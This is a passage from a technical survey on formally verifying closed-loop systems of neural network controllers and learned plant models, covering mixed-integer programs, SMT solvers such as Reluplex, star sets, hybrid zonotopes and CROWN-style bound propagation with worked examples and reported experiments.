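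The tool also found a flaw in the controller. Akintunde and colleagues checked whether a pendulum leaning left and falling left could speed up beyond a set limit within one step. The solver returned a state in which the controller pushes the pendulum slightly further to the left. It proved that no such state exists in the mirror-image case on the right, so the controller treats the two sides differently. Simulation might have found the failure on the left, but it couldn't have provided this proof.

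They acknowledge that these results depend on how closely the networks approximate the pendulum, and that the approximation matters more over longer horizons. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) addresses this problem for plants with known equations by training a network to reduce both its average and its largest error, then using a verifier to prove a limit on the error over the whole domain. That limit can serve as the bound on the disturbance w_t.

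In *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018) also started from a neural plant model. They trained the plant networks on data simulated from differential equations with two to four state variables. They then trained each controller by running the joined loop forward for several steps and adjusting the controller's weights to reduce a loss on the resulting states. To verify the loop, they computed a polytope around the reachable set and checked that the polytope eventually lies inside a target region and that the loop then stays there.

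To find the largest value of an output, the solver Sherlock alternates between gradient search and a MILP. It starts from a sample input and follows the gradient uphill until the value stops improving. It then solves a MILP to check whether any input gives a value higher by at least a tolerance ε. If so, the gradient search resumes from that input. Otherwise, the best value found plus ε is a proven upper bound.

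The joined networks had between 269 and 778 hidden neurons. Computing the reachable sets took 7.5 seconds for the smallest loop, with one time step per program, and two and a half minutes for the largest, with two steps per program. A loop with only 425 neurons took 63 minutes because each program covered five steps. Proving that the state of this loop stays in the target region took 112 minutes, with 16 steps per program.

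After i single-step analyses, a bound can be more than iε from the best possible, contrary to what Dutta and colleagues state. If the loop multiplies the state by ten, it also multiplies the first step's error by ten, so the error after two steps can reach 11ε. A single program covering both steps applies the tolerance only once, so the error stays within ε.

*Sherlock*, a later paper by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, compares the alternating search with a single large MILP, running both on one processor core. On a network with 762 neurons, the alternating search took 38 seconds and the single MILP took 56 seconds. On a network with 3,057 neurons, the alternating search took 67 minutes and the single MILP took 15 hours. The larger network has exactly as many neurons as four copies of a 762-neuron loop from the 2018 paper, with three linking neurons at each joint. If it was built that way,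 the advantage of the alternating search grows with the horizon.

Both 2018 papers fix the number of steps in each program. Akintunde and colleagues also describe a search over all horizons that stops once a further step adds no new states, which may never happen. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the environment can respond in more than one way, reachability without a fixed horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

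### Mixed-integer programs in 2025 and 2026

More recent work also uses mixed-integer programs to design controllers for learned plants. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, computed a set of states within which a suitable controller can keep a car forever. Their plant model was a ReLU network with hidden layers of eight and four neurons, trained on a million samples from the equations for a car in a lane.

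The method divided the safe region into 1,024 cells. For each cell, it used a mixed-integer program with linear constraints and a quadratic objective to search for one steering angle that returns every state in the cell to the current set. If no such angle existed, the method split the cell or removed it from the set. Because the program tracks a whole box of states, each ReLU needs three binary variables to indicate whether the neuron is always off, always on, or changes within the box. The procedure stopped after 27 rounds and 5,478 solver calls averaging 0.077 seconds each, or about seven minutes.

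A second program of the same type then steered the car by planning five steps ahead. It took 7 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to run during driving because the car's time step is 0.1 seconds. The guarantee covers only the learned model. Li, Wei and colleagues measured the model's error on samples and left its mismatch with the original equations to future work.

Searching for one steering angle per cell avoids having to solve one MILP nested inside another, which is very difficult. *ShardNet* (2026), which is about training controllers under hard constraints, uses a MILP to check, for a piecewise linear plant, whether a particular state and control input break an invariance condition involving a ReLU network. Checking all states and inputs at once would require the nested MILP. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*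 (2026) uses the binary ReLU encoding to prove stability.

Network size remains the main obstacle. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that full MILPs generally give inaccurate bounds once a network has hundreds of unstable neurons, even with commercial solvers. It proposes a partial MILP, which keeps binary variables for selected neurons and relaxes the rest. This is still sound, because relaxing a neuron only adds possible behaviors, but it is no longer complete. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep the unrolled loop as one graph but replace the MILP solver with linear bounds computed for each branch on graphics processors. Their plants have known equations, which they also enclose in linear bounds.

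### Rounding and solver tolerance

The guarantees above assume exact arithmetic, but most MILP solvers round their calculations and tolerate small constraint violations. Suppose a solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero. If ū is 1,000, the constraint y ≤ ūδ lets a neuron that should be off output up to 0.01, compared with 0.00001 if ū is 1. Tight bounds therefore improve accuracy as well as speed.

An error of this kind enlarges the set of points that the solver accepts, so it tends to cause false alarms, which the user can catch by running the networks from the reported starting state. A false report of infeasibility is more serious, and can come from rounding inside the solver or in the calculation of ℓ and ū. Akintunde and colleagues accept that rounding could invalidate a result, but report no problems in their experiments. This is only weakly reassuring, because a missed failure leaves no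 trajectory to check. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to exploit such errors systematically, and concludes that no complete verifier then available that used floating-point arithmetic offered a guarantee.

One reply is to check the solver's proof separately. When a linear program is infeasible, some weighted sum of its constraints is always a contradiction. In the running example, suppose states of 1.5 or more are unsafe. The constraints include x₂ = 2r₀ − x₀ and 2r₀ ≤ x₀ + 1, which give x₂ ≤ 1. Adding x₂ ≥ 1.5 gives 1.5 ≤ 1. A small program can check this in exact fractions, however the solver found it. A branch-and-bound proof needs one such contradiction for each branch where the search stopped. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) develops certificates in exact fractions for ReLU networks.

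Another option is a MILP solver that uses exact arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks* points out that the bounds given to the solver must also be exact, and that the result applies only to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, which standard deep learning libraries don't offer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that floating-point results depend on the number format and the order of operations, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

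In a closed loop, the user can include this difference in the disturbance w_t if its effect on the next state has a proven limit. That limit is usually small compared with the learned model's error. Li, Wei and colleagues measured squared errors of up to about 0.00012 for their lane-keeping network, or errors of up to about 0.01 in the predicted state. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a number near 1 by less than 0.0000001. Enlarging the disturbance does not correct a false report of infeasibility, so the solver's proof still needs a separate check.

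## SMT solvers and exact propagation of sets

A mixed-integer program gives each unstable neuron a binary variable, and a general-purpose solver searches for a failing trajectory. SMT solvers built for neural networks run the same kind of search, but they fix a neuron as on or off only when necessary. Set-based methods compute the whole reachable set at each step and check whether it intersects the unsafe set. Both SMT solvers and set-based methods can be exact when the controller and dynamics model are ReLU networks.

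### The loop as a formula

An SMT solver accepts constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not". For a closed loop, the formula contains the same conditions as the mixed-integer program: the trajectory starts in X₀ and follows the controller and the plant at every step. A chain of "or"s then covers every step at which the trajectory could enter the unsafe set B:

x₁ ∈ B or x₂ ∈ B or … or x_T ∈ B.

Engineers call this method bounded model checking, because the proof covers a bounded number of steps.

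A ReLU with input v and output y is also an "or", because either v ≥ 0 and y = v, or v ≤ 0 and y = 0. A standard SMT solver has one component that picks a side of every "or" and another that checks whether the resulting linear constraints are consistent. In the worst case, it has to check every combination of sides. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave four general-purpose SMT solvers eight simple questions about networks with 300 ReLUs, with a four-hour limit per question. Two of the solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each.

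### How Reluplex postpones the case splits

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It assigns a value to every variable and updates these values as it searches. The values always satisfy the network's linear equations, but some may lie outside their bounds, and some ReLU outputs may not match their inputs. The solver repairs the bounds first and then the ReLUs, one at a time, by changing either the input or the output of a mismatched neuron. Each repair can create new violations, because the equations link the changed variable to others. If nothing is left to repair, the values describe a real trajectory. If the linear constraints contradict each other even when the ReLU constraints are ignored, no solution exists.

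Repairs can go on forever, as the first step of the running example shows. Suppose we ask whether x₁ can equal 0.2. The plant's neuron must then be on, so x − 2r + 1 = 0.2, or r = (x + 0.8)/2, where r is the output of the controller's neuron. If the solver starts at x = 0, the equation sets r to 0.4, but a ReLU with input 0 should output 0. The solver can raise x to 0.4 to match r, but the equation then moves r to 0.6. Raising x to 0.6 moves r to 0.7, and each further repair of this kind halves the gap between x and r without closing it.

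Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and splits the problem when the count reaches a limit, which Katz and colleagues set at five. One branch adds x ≥ 0 and r = x, and the other adds x ≤ 0 and r = 0. In the first branch the equation becomes x = (x + 0.8)/2, so x = 0.8. The split would have been unnecessary if the solver had repaired r instead of x, because setting r to 0 would have moved x to −0.8, where the ReLU holds.

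Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. Reluplex repeatedly tightens the bounds on each variable, which can show that a neuron is always on or always off. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the solver identifies which split caused it and undoes every later one.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound, the method that MILP solvers use. The main difference is that Reluplex tries to repair a neuron before branching on it.

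Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and recommended whether to turn. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three of them quickly and timed out on the rest. A harder property concerned how the networks score the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours total, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four.

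These questions concern a controller at a single time step. Thirty steps of a loop with such a controller would contain 9,000 ReLUs, not counting any in the plant.

Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers for speed. They measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 simplex steps and rebuilt the equations if it was too large. They say this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Julian and Kochenderfer saw a mild effect of rounding error when they used Reluplex to list the actions their controller could take in each cell of the state space. It returned three actions that occur only just outside a cell. Extra actions do not invalidate a safety proof. Random sampling missed an action that does occur, which could make a proof unsound.

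The solver Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the current version, which researchers have applied to many kinds of verification problems.

### Bounded model checking of a closed loop

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, measured how verification time grows with the horizon. Their plants had known equations, and their solver combined the SMT solver Z3 with Gurobi. For the underpowered car in a valley, with a controller that had one hidden neuron and chose among three actions, verification took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) at any horizon beyond 38 steps. For a cart-pole, it exceeded that time at any horizon beyond 10 steps.

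The car's controller is a very simple network, so most of the computation must come from repeating it and the plant at every step. An equivalent decision tree has three leaves, which allows 3³⁸ sequences of leaves over 38 steps, or more than 10¹⁸. Most of these sequences can't occur, but the solver has to rule them out. Replacing the network with the tree raised the limit from 38 steps to 64, because the formula for a tree needs no variables for hidden neurons.

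Chang and colleagues used a different method to reach 200 steps. They enclosed the reachable set in a rectangle every step or two and started a new query from that rectangle, which loosened the bounds.

### Star sets

A more precise version of this idea carries the exact set forward instead of a rectangle. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, do this with star sets. A star set, or star, has a center c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m and a list of linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, α_m. It contains every point

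x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. To write a box as a star, take its midpoint as the center and one basis vector for each state variable, and let every coefficient range from −1 to 1.

An affine layer Wx + b maps a star to another star. The new center is Wc + b, each basis vector v_i becomes Wv_i, and the constraints stay the same. This takes only matrix multiplication, while the same operation takes more computation than any other step in methods that describe a polyhedron by inequalities on x itself. Intersecting a star with a half-space is also easy, because an inequality on x becomes one more inequality on the coefficients.

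For a ReLU, the verifier solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values of the neuron's input over the star. If the input is never negative, the star stays as it is. If it is never positive, the verifier sets that neuron's entry to zero in the center and in every basis vector. If it can have either sign, the verifier splits the star in two. One star gains the constraint that the input is at least zero and otherwise stays the same. The other gains the opposite constraint, and the verifier sets its entries for that neuron to zero.

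In the worst case, every unstable neuron doubles the number of stars. But the stars don't depend on each other, so different processor cores can handle them.

### The running example with stars

The initial set [−1, 1] is a star with center 0, basis vector 1 and one coefficient α between −1 and 1, so x = α. The input to the controller's neuron is also α, which can have either sign, and the star splits at zero. The plant needs both the state x and the neuron's output r, so each new star carries the pair:

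| | Star with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | Star with −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| State and neuron output (x, r) | (α, α) | (α, 0) |
| Input to the plant's neuron, x − 2r + 1 | 1 − α | 1 + α |
| State x₁ | 1 − α | 1 + α |
| State x₂ | α | −α |

No later neuron splits the stars. The tightened MILP bounds showed that all the other neurons in the first two steps are always on, and the same holds in later steps because the state stays between 0 and 1. Two stars are therefore enough for any horizon.

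Both stars cover the interval [0, 1] at every step after the start, but their coefficients still relate each state to the initial state α. Suppose states of 0.8 or more are unsafe at step 2. The constraint x₂ ≥ 0.8 becomes α ≥ 0.8 on one star and α ≤ −0.8 on the other. Together, these inequalities give every initial state that leads to failure, while an SMT or MILP solver would return one of them.

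### Exact and approximate stars

The splitting method is called exact-star in the tool NNV. NNV also has approx-star, which never splits. For each unstable neuron, approx-star adds a new coefficient β for the neuron's output and constrains β to the triangle that the MILP relaxation uses, so each layer produces a single star.

In the running example, β takes the place of r₀ in the MILP relaxation, so the same inequalities keep the next state, x₁ = α − 2β + 1, between 0 and 1. Approx-star therefore finds the correct range. But the star also allows α = 0 with β = 0.5, which gives x₁ = 0, although the real loop maps a starting state of 0 to 1. As a result, the method could fail to prove a property that relates x₁ to the starting state.

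In closed loops, Tran and colleagues split stars exactly within each time step but use another approximation between steps, replacing the resulting stars with the smallest box that contains them all. They tested this on an emergency braking system for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The controller, which had hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, chose a braking force. It was joined to a second network, with 80 neurons, that modelled part of the plant by converting the braking force and the car's speed into an acceleration. Linear equations then updated the distance and speed every 1/15 of a second.

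The second network receives both the speed and a braking force that depends on the speed. Interval and polyhedron methods lost this dependence, and after two steps their sets were too large to be useful. Stars kept it, because the force and the speed are functions of the same coefficients. The initial distance was between 97 and 97.5 meters and the initial speed between 25.2 and 25.5 meters per second.

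| Time steps | Exact stars | One box after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 s | 10 s |
| 10 | 32 s | 21 s |
| 20 | 163 s | 43 s |
| 30 | 400 s | 64 s |
| 40 | 532 s | 83 s |
| 50 | 831 s | 104 s |

The boxes were almost as tight as the exact sets for the first 45 steps and only slightly looser for the last five. The small initial set and the simple equations of motion probably helped. A box discards the relationship between distance and speed, and losing that kind of information can matter much more in other control loops.

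Tran and colleagues then searched for the highest safe speed at different distances. They raised the upper limit on the initial speed in small increments until they could no longer prove safety over 50 steps. Between 90 and 100 meters from the obstacle, the limit was 26 meters per second.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Exact propagation with star sets becomes impractical when there are too many pieces to store. A hybrid zonotope stores all the pieces in one description by representing the splits with binary variables, much as the MILP encoding does.

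A zonotope is the set of points c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξ_m g_m, where the vectors g_i are called generators and each coefficient ξ_i can take any value from −1 to 1. A constrained zonotope also requires the coefficients to satisfy linear equations. A hybrid zonotope adds coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. As Zhang and Xu explain in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, a hybrid zonotope with k binary coefficients is equivalent to a union of 2^k constrained zonotopes, some of which may be empty.

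Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, give a formula for the graph of a single ReLU. For an input v between −1 and 1 and an output y, it becomes

v = (1 − ξ₁ − ξ₂ − β)/2, y = (1 − ξ₂)/2,

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + β = 1, ξ₂ + ξ₄ − β = 1,

where β is now the binary coefficient. If β = 1, the last equation requires ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2, which is possible only if both equal 1. Then y = 0, and v ranges from −1 to 0 as ξ₁ varies. If β = −1, the other equation forces ξ₁ to equal 1, so v and y both equal (1 − ξ₂)/2 and range from 0 to 1. The two values of β therefore give the two line segments of the ReLU.

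In the running example, v is the initial state and y is the output of the controller's neuron. Substituting them into x₁ = v − 2y + 1 gives x₁ = (1 − ξ₁ + ξ₂ − β)/2. This single set, with one binary coefficient, contains both stars.

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a network with n ReLUs needs 4n continuous generators, n binary generators and 3n constraints. The description therefore grows linearly with n, even when the number of pieces grows exponentially. In Zhang and Xu's earlier construction, the description could grow exponentially. *zonoLAB* (2023), a MATLAB toolbox, builds the linear-size version automatically.

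Writing down a hybrid zonotope takes little computation, but checking whether it intersects the unsafe set requires solving a MILP. Zhang and colleagues timed both tasks for a loop with a linear plant, two state variables and a controller with 15 hidden neurons. They computed backward reachable sets, which contain all the states that lead to a target set after a given number of steps. Building exact sets for five steps took 0.045 seconds, and solving the MILPs that proved safety took 0.64 seconds. Each step added 17 binary generators, 15 for the controller's ReLUs and two for the ReLUs that clip the control input, so the last set had 85. Two approximate methods took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds, and both raised false alarms.

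The MILPs become harder to solve as networks grow. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier that offers hybrid zonotopes among other sets, reports that hybrid zonotopes work only for small networks so far.

### Loops of recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network has hidden neurons that keep their values from one time step to the next. Each hidden layer computes

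h_t = ReLU(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x z_t + b),

where h_{t−1} is the layer's own output at the previous step and z_t is the current output of the layer before it. Such a network can model a plant whose behavior depends on its history. A loop of two recurrent networks does not fit the form x_{t+1} = g(x_t), because the next state also depends on the hidden values. One solution is to unroll the loop into a large feedforward network.

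Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, pass a hybrid zonotope through the layers of the plant and controller one time step at a time, instead of building that network. When a layer needs both its own previous output and the current output of the layer before it, they combine the sets for these two outputs so that their shared coefficients take the same values in both. The combined set contains only pairs of hidden values that come from the same initial state.

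For each step t, the result is a set of pairs (x₁, x_t), where x₁ is the initial state in the paper's numbering. The values of x_t paired with an x₁ in the initial set form the exact forward reachable set. The values of x₁ paired with an x_t in a target set form the exact backward reachable set.

The problem grows with the horizon even without an unrolled network, because each unstable neuron at each step adds one binary generator, four continuous generators and three constraints. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of binary generators. They first use CROWN to bound the input of every neuron at every step. For each unstable neuron with input between ℓ and ū, they compute the area of its triangle relaxation, −ℓū/2. They encode the neurons with the largest areas exactly, up to the limit, and use the triangle relaxation for the rest. Raising the limit can only shrink the resulting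 sets, which become exact when the limit reaches the number of unstable neurons.

The area is a heuristic, because a neuron with a large triangle may have little effect on the final state if the weights after it are small.

Their main experiment uses two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and two control forces. A recurrent network with four hidden units models the plant, and another with eight imitates an existing controller. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the analysis runs to step 5, 0.4 seconds after the start. The number of unstable neurons rises from three at step 2 to nine at step 5. The computed sets are exact with a limit of nine, while lowering the limit to two produces larger sets that contain the exact ones. Zhang and Xu also choose a small unsafe region, compute every initial state that reaches it at step 5, and trace the sequences of states in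 between. They test only tiny networks and report no running times, so the experiment shows that the method works but gives little evidence of how it scales.

### A verdict or a set

An SMT solver checks whether the loop can reach a given unsafe set. It can stop at the first failure it finds and return that trajectory. If the loop is safe, the solver may be able to rule out many cases at once, because it only needs to show that none of them reaches the unsafe set. Changing the unsafe set requires a new search.

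Exact set propagation computes every piece of the reachable set, including pieces far from any danger, so it can do more work than needed to check a single easy property. Once the set is stored, however, the user can check it against other unsafe sets without analyzing the networks again. Each check takes one linear program per piece if the set is stored as stars, or a MILP if it is stored as a hybrid zonotope. The user can also check properties that are hard to express as a linear formula. In the braking system, safety depended on the time to collision, a nonlinear function of distance, speed and acceleration, so Tran and colleagues computed the reachable sets first and then bounded that function over them.

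Sets also make it easier to extend the horizon. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) compared an exact set method with Reluplex on bounded model checking of three neural controllers. The set method could be significantly faster, mainly because it reused the set from each step as the starting point for the next. With Reluplex, the formula grows with the horizon. In the running example, the reachable set stops changing after the first step, so the calculation can stop there and the result holds for every later step.

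## Linear bound propagation through the joined graph

SMT solvers and exact set methods have to account for every combination of on and off neurons that the loop can produce. Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, then working backward from the quantity of interest until the bound depends only on the initial state. The result is usually looser than an exact answer, but according to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, so a verifier can run it many times on smaller pieces of the problem.

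### Two lines for each neuron

CROWN starts from the triangle relaxation used for MILPs, where v is the neuron's input, y is its output, and ℓ and ū are the bounds on v. It keeps the triangle's upper edge, or chord:

y ≤ ū(v − ℓ)/(ū − ℓ).

It replaces the two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, with a single line through the origin:

y ≥ αv, where α is any number from 0 to 1.

This line never rises above the ReLU, because αv is at most the output v when v is positive and at most the output 0 when v is negative. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of the triangle's lower edges, and values in between give a weighted average of the two. With only one line on each side, the verifier can substitute the lines directly into an expression instead of solving a linear program.

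### The backward pass

To find an upper bound on a quantity in the network, such as a state variable at step 2, we first write the quantity as an exact linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. Then we replace each unstable ReLU output with its chord if its coefficient is positive, or with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. Neither replacement can decrease the expression, so it remains an upper bound.

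The expression now depends on the inputs to that layer, which are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs. We substitute those functions and repeat until only the initial state remains. We then maximize the resulting linear function over the box of initial states by setting each variable to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if its coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, the chord and the lower line swap roles.

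The chord requires the range of each neuron's input. Li and colleagues recommend finding these ranges with the same backward pass, starting from the earliest neurons, because this gives the tightest results.

In the running example, the first input to the plant's ReLU is

s = x − 2r + 1, with r = ReLU(x) and x in [−1, 1].

The two lines for the controller's neuron are r ≤ (x + 1)/2 and r ≥ αx. Since r has a negative coefficient, the lower bound on s uses the chord:

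s ≥ x − (x + 1) + 1 = 0.

The upper bound uses the lower line:

s ≤ x − 2αx + 1 = 1 + (1 − 2α)x,

which is at most 1 + |1 − 2α| on the box.

| Method | Computed range of s |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−2, 2] |
| Backward pass, α = 0 or α = 1 | [0, 2] |
| Backward pass, α = 0.5 | [0, 1], exact |

The lower bound of 0 comes from the chord, so it holds for every α. It proves that the plant's neuron is always on, which intervals could not show. The slope α determines how tight the upper bound is.

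The slope also affects which neurons are stable at the next step. The controller's second neuron is always on because its input is x₁ = s, which is never negative. The input to the plant's second ReLU is therefore 1 − x₁ = 2r − x. Since r has a positive coefficient, the lower bound is (2α − 1)x. With α = 0 or α = 1, the minimum of this bound is −1, and the neuron looks unstable. With α = 0.5, the bound is 0, which proves that the neuron is always on.

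### Crossing from the plant into the controller

Obtaining the exact range depends on two terms in x cancelling. The state reaches the plant's neuron through the skip connection, which contributes x, and through the controller, which contributes −2r, or −2αx after the substitution. The backward pass adds the two coefficients, which sum to zero at α = 0.5. A separate analysis of the controller would already have replaced r with the range [0, 1], which doesn't keep r's dependence on x, so the terms could not cancel.

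The algorithm that Li and colleagues describe propagates linear bounds through any graph. It adds up the coefficients that reach each node and moves on from a node only when every operation that uses the node's output has contributed. The state at each time step feeds both the controller and the plant, so its total includes coefficients from both. The algorithm treats the edges between the controller and the plant, and between one time step and the next, like any other edge. A bound on the state at step T can therefore be a linear function of the initial state.

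The pass keeps linear relationships but loses curvature. With α = 0.5, the upper bound on s is 1 for every x, even though the true value is 1 − |x|. The computed range is exact, but the bound would not help prove that a loop starting at x = 1 reaches 0.

### Choosing the slopes

We could find the best slope by hand in the running example, but a large network has a slope for every unstable neuron, and the best values depend on the quantity being bounded. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing at any point.

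If the neurons' input ranges are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as solving the linear relaxation. We can see why in the running example, where we tightened the MILP by hand. We summed r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x to get 2r ≥ x, which is the lower line with α = 0.5. Adjusting the slopes can also give a tighter bound than the linear program, because it can tighten the input ranges at the same time, while the linear program keeps them fixed. Xu and colleagues report that their verifier, which runs mostly on a graphics processor, is about 30 times faster on standard benchmarks than a basic branch-and-bound verifier that solves linear programs.

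### Splitting neurons

When the best slopes leave the bound too loose, the verifier can split an unstable neuron into "on" and "off" cases, as MILP and SMT solvers do. But the plain backward pass does not enforce the condition that defines each case. If the controller's neuron in the running example is on, then r = x and s = 1 − x. Maximizing s over the whole box still gives 2, at x = −1, where the neuron is off.

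Ignoring these conditions can also make the verifier incomplete. Some combinations of cases are contradictory, so no initial state satisfies them, but the backward pass can't detect this. Xu and colleagues therefore call a linear programming solver when they need to rule out such combinations.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the condition into the bound itself. In the "on" case x is at least 0, so for any β ≥ 0 the term βx is also at least 0, and we can add it to an upper bound:

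s ≤ 1 − x + βx.

Setting the Lagrange multiplier β to 1 gives s ≤ 1. In the "off" case, r = 0 and x ≤ 0, so s ≤ 1 + x − βx, and β = 1 again gives s ≤ 1. For a neuron deeper in the network, β multiplies that neuron's input, and the backward pass propagates the extra term to the initial state with the other terms.

The verifier adjusts the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps, and these two sets of parameters give α,β-CROWN its name. The method is complete because it can keep splitting until no unstable neurons remain. On a common set of image-classification problems, Wang and colleagues found it up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

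### Splitting the initial set

The verifier can also split the box of initial states. In the running example, splitting [−1, 1] at zero leaves the controller's neuron always off in one half and always on in the other. Both halves give the exact range [0, 1], with no slopes or multipliers to choose. In larger networks, a smaller box narrows the input range of most neurons, which makes some stable and tightens the relaxation of the others. Splitting this way settles every question except those whose worst case lies exactly on the safety threshold.

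The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually cut the variable with the largest |a_i| times its width, where a_i is its coefficient in the linear bound. This variable contributes most to the spread of the bound.

Halving a box along each of its n variables produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is 16 for the cart-pole's four state variables and 4,096 for a quadrotor's twelve. This is infeasible for an image classifier with thousands of pixel inputs, so Xu and colleagues split neurons instead. Input splitting suits closed loops because unrolling adds neurons but no state variables. A cart-pole loop has four inputs whether it runs for one step or thirty. Disturbances remove this advantage because each step then adds new inputs.

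Shen and Chou measured the effect of splitting in a tool that combines CROWN with Taylor expansions. In one test, cutting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the reachable set from 91.9 to 27.6. The running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds, because a graphics processor handles the pieces in parallel. Splitting helped less with a ten-joint robot arm whose joint velocities were uncertain. Using 512 pieces, which takes nine halvings, or fewer than one per joint, narrowed the range of the arm's tip by only 13% in one direction and 27% in the other. The arm's dynamics were known equations, but the number of pieces would grow in the same way for a learned plant with as many uncertain variables.

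### Using α,β-CROWN

Once the loop is a PyTorch module, the interface that Li and colleagues describe needs only its input and output variables and the constraints. For two steps of the running example, with states of 1.5 or more counted as unsafe, the code looks like this:

```python
class TwoSteps(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        x1 = torch.relu(x - 2 * torch.relu(x) + 1)
        x2 = torch.relu(x1 - 2 * torch.relu(x1) + 1)
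        return torch.cat([x1, x2], dim=1)

x, y = input_vars(1), output_vars(2)
solver = ABCrownSolver(TwoSteps(), x, y)
query = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x, output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=(x >= -1.0) & (x <= 1.0),
    output_constraints=(y[0] < 1.5) & (y[1] < 1.5))
print(solver.verify(constraints=query).status)
```

The output constraints describe the safe behavior the user wants to prove, and they must be strict inequalities. The module must return a single tensor, so the code joins the two states.

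The `verify` function returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". In a typical control problem, the tool first searches for a failure by following gradients from a large batch of initial states. If it finds none, it tries a single round of bound propagation. If that is inconclusive, it starts to split the initial set and keeps searching for failures in the smaller pieces.

Two other functions are useful for closed loops. `compute_bounds` returns a box around the output and, on request, the linear bounds. By default it refines the box for up to 360 seconds, but limiting it to one iteration gives the plain CROWN bound. `minimize` searches for the input that gives the lowest output, so it can also plan control actions through a learned model.

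Besides ReLU, the dynamics can use smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid, as well as convolutions, products, division and trigonometric functions. The tool has linear bounds for each. People who already have scripts for dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, can use them through a compatibility layer by changing only the import statement.

### Training a controller for the verifier

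In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) used α,β-CROWN on loops in which the plant is a ReLU network. They kept the dynamics network fixed and trained the controller so that verification would succeed, rather than trying to verify a finished controller.

They started from a controller trained with ordinary safe reinforcement learning, which rewards progress toward a goal and discourages safety violations. They then trained it further in phases. In phase k, the verifier bounds the state after k steps for each cell of a grid over the initial set. If a cell's bounds overlap the unsafe set, the training loss includes a penalty for the overlap. Suppose a state variable must avoid the interval [a, b], and the verifier's bounds on it are [p, q]. The penalty is

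max(q − a, 0) · max(b − p, 0),

which is zero exactly when the bounds lie entirely on one side of the interval. The bounds are differentiable functions of the controller's weights, so training can reduce the penalty by gradient descent. The phase ends when every cell passes or the training reaches a fixed number of rounds, and k then increases by one.

Training for a later step can make an earlier step unsafe again. Wu and colleagues therefore record the cells that came close to the unsafe set in earlier phases and include them in later training.

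Long horizons also make the computation graph too large for GPU memory. To reduce its size, the researchers divide the horizon into stretches and pass only a box from one stretch to the next. For 20 steps of lane following, this cut the time for 20 training rounds on one cell from 186 seconds to 25.

Some cells may still fail after all the phases. Wu and colleagues group these cells by the constraint they violate, fine-tune a copy of the controller for each group, and repeat until every initial state has a verified controller. When the system starts, it looks up its initial state and uses the matching controller from then on.

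The researchers tested the method on five tasks. In lane following, a car must stay near the center of its lane and within limits on angle and speed. In the other four, a car or quadrotor must reach a goal while avoiding five obstacles. Small networks with two hidden layers approximated the known equations of motion. For comparison, the researchers trained controllers with five existing safe reinforcement learning methods.

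| Task | State variables | ReLUs in the dynamics network | Verified steps | Verified steps, best baseline | Reward | Reward, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
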